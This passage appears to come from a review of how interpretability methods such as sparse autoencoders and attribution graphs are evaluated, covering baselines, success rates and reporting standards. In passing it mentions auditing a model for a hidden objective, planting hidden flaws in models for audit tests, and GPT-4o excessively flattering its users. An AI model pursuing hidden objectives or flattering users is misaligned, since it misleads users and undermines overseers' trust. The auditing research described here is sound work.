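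But the two studies tested different things. *AxBench* fixed the concepts first and scored a latent for each, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a good latent. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but a person with a particular concept in mind may not find one for it. Their method also needs labelled text, and anyone who has that can calculate a difference in means without training an SAE.

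The evidence that better training would help is weaker. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

### Concepts nobody knew to look for

All three comparisons have a more basic limitation, which is that each starts with a concept someone can already name. A commenter on DeepMind's post observed that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for detecting such a concept, since it can use everything in the activations, while an SAE loses some of that information. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, argues that the negative results come from tasks where the concept is an input, and the successes from tasks where it is an output. For example, an auditor may want to find out what is biasing a model without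 having a list of possible causes.

In DeepMind's project, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team realised that only the harmless data contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. These corrections probably helped the linear probe as well.

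Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. A latent that was active mainly on punctuation separated the two classes with a score of 0.82, because the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. When they ran their logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it too was most active on punctuation, so the simpler method could have revealed the flaw. However, they already knew what to look for from the SAE, so the comparison favours the baseline too much.

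They also found a single latent that detected ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. Logistic regression picked out such sentences too, but the latent was considerably more accurate on sentences where a panel of three language models disagreed with the original label. This is a success for SAEs, though it comes from one dataset, and language models supplied the correct answers.

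Simple methods have also caught up on other discovery tasks. Marks reported that searching the training data by meaning did well in an exercise where investigators had to uncover a model's hidden objective. He still saw a use for SAEs when researchers know what is misleading a classifier but have no labelled data to isolate it. He and his colleagues had used SAE latents this way to remove the influence of gender from a profession classifier. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but he did not accept that the same method would work on harder versions.

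The claim about unknown concepts is plausible but has been tested less strictly than the claim about known ones. When the concept is known, methods can be scored against correct answers, but a striking discovery may never be compared with what another method would find. SAEs also recovered mostly common features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, and the unknown problems that worry an auditor may well be rare. Researchers could run a fair test by planting hidden flaws in a model, as Casper and colleagues did, and giving some teams an SAE and others simpler tools, without telling any of them what to look for.

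### Understanding apart from performance

In late 2025, the Google DeepMind team extended its argument from SAEs to the whole field. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift from complete reverse engineering to problems that matter for safety, with progress measured on tasks that stand in for those problems. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

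In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), *AxBench* co-author Christopher Potts defended research that doesn't immediately improve performance. He compared AI without scientific theories to structural engineering without models of wind, and argued that deep causal theories eventually lead to new techniques, even when ad hoc experiments seem to take fewer resources. He also argued that interpretability had already produced improvements. In 2013, researchers used a new way of visualising an image network to design a better one, and the discovery of induction heads later helped others design alternatives to the transformer.

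These cases show that analysis can be useful, but not how often, because Potts chose cases where it had been. He also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes the record look stronger than it would for circuits or SAEs alone. None of his main examples depends on an SAE. He conceded that he had no success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, no analysis of its circuits helped to explain or fix the problem. If he had to assess a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

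A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a stronger version of the argument, that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories in advance. This is a reason to fund some research without an obvious application, but it helps less in deciding which research, because supporters of any method could say the same.

Practical tasks can mislead too. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports DeepMind's change of direction, warns that once researchers optimise for a task, it tends to drift from the goal it represents. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pursuing a metric will crowd out understanding altogether. A steering method could, for instance, score higher with *AxBench*'s judge without giving users better control. But researchers who claim to understand a model still need to test that claim, for example by predicting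 what the model will do in a new situation, or they will face the same complaint about untested interpretations.

### Who made the comparisons

Researchers have largely answered the complaint that nobody compared SAEs with simpler methods for steering and detecting known concepts, and the simpler methods usually did better. Much of the evidence came from people who had built SAEs and hoped they would do well, which makes the negative results more credible. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent. *AxBench* came from a separate group at Stanford, which was promoting its own method.

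The answer is much less complete for other uses of interpretability. None of these studies tested whether a circuit helps anyone do a job better than a simpler method would. MIB found that SAE latents did no better than neurons, but this only compares interpretability methods with each other. The choice of tasks is also open to dispute. Marks thought researchers had shown poor judgement about which applications interpretability had a realistic chance of helping with, and Nanda agreed that they could choose substantially better.

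## Attribution graphs: case studies published with scores and failure rates

Researchers kept publishing striking examples after they had metrics, but some began to report how often their methods fail. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model gets from a particular prompt to its next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described and tested the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Their case studies are as tidy as the early showcase figures that Casper criticised, but they come with scores, failed prompts and an estimated success rate.

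### From a prompt to a graph

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so researchers can substitute it for the MLP, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents.

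A replacement model runs on these latents instead of the original model's MLPs. The best one for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. These prompts were moderately hard: the original model got them right, but with less than 80 percent confidence.

To study a single prompt, the team therefore corrects the replacement model. It adds error nodes to make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong, and holds the attention patterns (which tokens each head attends to) at their original values. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

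The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens. An edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

A = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st is the strength of the connection on this prompt. A latent's incoming edges add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. The default settings typically remove about 90 percent of the nodes and lose about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.

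### The replacement and completeness scores

Error nodes receive no input and nobody can interpret them, so any influence that starts at one is unexplained. To measure this unexplained influence, the team takes the absolute value of each edge weight, then rescales the weights so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the two scores. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, averaged over all nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens without passing through an error.

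Suppose a graph is a single chain from a token through two latents to the output. The latents and the output each get 80 percent of their input from the previous node and 20 percent from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80, because these shares are the same at all three nodes. The replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because the chain loses a fifth of the remaining influence at each of its three steps.

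On one real prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores probably differ so much because paths through the ordinary transcoders are longer. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. Losing 20 percent per step over 2.3 steps leaves 0.60, and losing 22 percent per step over 3.7 steps leaves 0.40.

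Shorter paths are easier to read but may not match the model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also builds up the concept over several layers, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. The cross-layer transcoder would then give the less accurate account despite its better replacement score.

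The scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with understanding. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, one of four designs ranked second on replacement despite having the worst reconstruction. The paper attributes this ranking to the design's larger number of active latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of a model's own neurons scores 1.0 because it leaves nothing out. Such a graph would be as hard to interpret as the neurons themselves.

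A graph's completeness score, unlike a circuit's completeness, does not involve ablating the original model, so it can be high even if that model works differently from the graph.

The scores also don't cover the simplified diagrams that most readers look at. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and pruning it to 27 nodes lowered this to 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the even smaller selections in their diagrams, because these leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as latents that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. They also left readers to judge whether the hand-made groups are sensible.

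### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not that they are common. One case study shows the model choosing a rhyme before it writes the line that ends in it. The researchers found latents for planned words in about half the poems they investigated.

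Suppose a paper shows ten well-explained prompts. If the researchers had drawn only ten prompts, at random, this would be strong evidence that the method usually works. A method that succeeds on less than 74 percent of prompts would explain all ten less than 5 percent of the time, and one that succeeds on 25 percent would do so about once in a million times (0.25¹⁰).

Researchers can keep trying prompts until they have ten successes to publish. At a success rate of 25 percent this takes about 40 attempts, and at 1 percent it takes about 1,000. The published examples could look the same in both cases, so on their own they show only that the rate isn't zero. If the paper states a rate of 25 percent, readers know the ten successes came with roughly 30 failures. An auditor who needs to understand three particular prompts can also work out that the method will explain all three only about 1.6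 percent of the time (0.25³), assuming they resemble the prompts already tried and the method succeeds or fails on each independently.

The published figure is rough, and Lindsey and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify precisely. For example, ten successes in 40 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 14 to 40 percent. The researchers also judged for themselves which results were "satisfying", and a stricter team might have counted fewer successes.

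Ameisen and colleagues explain many of the failures and give examples:

- **Attention:** The graphs take attention patterns as given. In a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model looked there. Earlier work on induction heads had explained this. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise leaves out how the model recognised the right year.
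- **Errors:** In a request for malware written in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused.
- **Inactive latents:** A model may give an answer because something has switched off the latents for "can't answer", but the graphs show only active latents by default.
- **Overly specific latents:** The team wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them.

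### Interventions on the chosen cases

Because a graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested their main conclusions on Claude itself. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph includes a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, the latents for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. The team then suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", as expected if the state is an intermediate step.

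The team labelled and grouped the latents before measuring the effects of these changes, and tried to choose the case studies before running the tests. This order makes it harder to adjust an interpretation, or drop a case, to suit the results.

The tests are still fairly lenient. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents and checked only whether the effects went in the right direction. They typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The procedure also holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues relied most on changes in Claude's answers.

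One of the addition experiments shows how misleading a single intervention can be. Claude correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had worked out the last digit by adding 9 to itself. But when they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to itself. They published both results and warned against reading much into the first.

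In broader tests, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. Making the same change in the corrected replacement model and the original had similar effects one layer later, but the two models diverged considerably over subsequent layers. A graph is therefore more trustworthy for neighbouring steps than for long chains of them, which are much of what makes the case studies interesting.

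### A showcase from 2026

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, made a more ambitious claim, that newer Claude models keep a small set of representations they can report on and reason with, much as some neuroscientists think the brain does. Their Jacobian lens finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary by measuring how activations affect the chance of producing that token, now or later, and averaging the effect over 1,000 prompts.

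The paper opens with lens readings from six prompts, including one in which the model detects a bug in code. Many experiments also start with a single example. In one, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model output it. When the team replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model output "Rugby".

They then repeated the swap across 14 categories, drawing the new items at random from each category and excluding any that were already among the model's ten most likely answers. This keeps them from making the effect look stronger by picking the swaps that work best or answers the model was already likely to give.

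As a control, the researchers split the model's full representation of each concept into a part made from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. After the researchers scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. Swapping the original lens directions did so in 88 percent.

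The controls rule out that any change of the same size would have the same effect. But the comparison favours the lens part, because the team defined lens directions by their effect on the words a model produces. Gurnee and colleagues accept that this definition makes some link with verbal report expected, and they also test reasoning and other abilities.

In another experiment, they told models to think about a concept while copying unrelated text. The concept often appeared in the lens, and almost never did without the instruction. But the instruction also names the concept, so this baseline doesn't separate obeying the instruction from reading the word. They report that merely mentioning a concept can have nearly as strong an effect.

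These random draws and baselines make the paper's general claims less dependent on its showcase examples. Lindsey and colleagues' figure of one in four is instead an estimate of how often an investigator who picks a prompt will learn something from it.

Anthropic also invited outside experts to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the neuroscientific theory of the global workspace, explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* that Anthropic was still revising the paper while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Such criticism can improve a paper before publication, though Anthropic chose the critics.

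### Proposals for reporting rules

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who want to use interpretability in medicine or other risky settings can't currently certify that a finding is valid. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

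Lan and colleagues' guideline on cherry-picking is to test a method on random or complete sets of data and report the negative cases. Another is to run the method where it should fail, such as on a random model. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and failed experiments, and refine such guidelines over time. Auditors would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Lan and colleagues cite precedents in other fields, including MIAME, which lists what biologists must report about gene-expression experiments, and GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence.

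The guidelines are deliberately general, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. *Circuit Tracing* and its companion paper show why more detail would help. They report negative cases, but a more precise guideline might also require researchers to list their prompts in advance and report the outcome for each.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, proposes an evaluation framework with five dimensions and a protocol for applying them. It also colour-codes citations in one overview to separate formally published work from work without peer review. Barez, Lan and Oozeer worked on both papers, so the two proposals are not independent evidence of agreement in the field.

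Lan and colleagues write that the field still has no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach, but some researchers follow parts of the advice. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares interventions on labelled groups of latents with interventions on random sets of the same size from the same layers. It also scores the simplified graphs by counting only influence that passes through the grouped latents, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had not scored their simplified graphs. A post on the same method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness, but only on two circuits for naming capitals, a task already familiar from the Dallas example.

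Other developers have adopted the two graph scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on two small models. These scores show that the software reproduces earlier results, but they don't measure how often researchers learn anything useful from a graph.

### Complaints that disclosure can answer

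Stating a success rate directly answers the complaint about selected examples. The examples are still the best cases, but readers know this and can allow for it. The rate also partly answers the complaint about uncorrected search by giving a rough idea of how many prompts the researchers tried. It doesn't correct for the choice of layer in the intervention tests or for the many ways of grouping latents. The random swaps in Gurnee and colleagues' study and the random groups of latents in the work on probe prompting address chance more directly.

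The interventions make the interpretations testable, and the Dallas experiment could easily have failed. But most of the interventions test only the outline of an explanation, while the graph implies much more detailed predictions about individual latents.

Disclosure did not change how researchers select tasks. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on cases where attention was not central to the computation, because their method can't explain cases where it is. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but the success rate could be lower on the behaviours that matter most to someone else.

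The complaint about selected measures still applies, since the team devised many of its evaluations itself. Other researchers can now compute the same scores on their own graphs, however. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed sparsified neurons, which are neurons with their weaker activations set to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a smaller advantage with other models and designs. At typical sparsity levels, transcoders from the Gemma Scope collection had higher replacement scores than sparsified neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Neither comparison included a method from outside interpretability.
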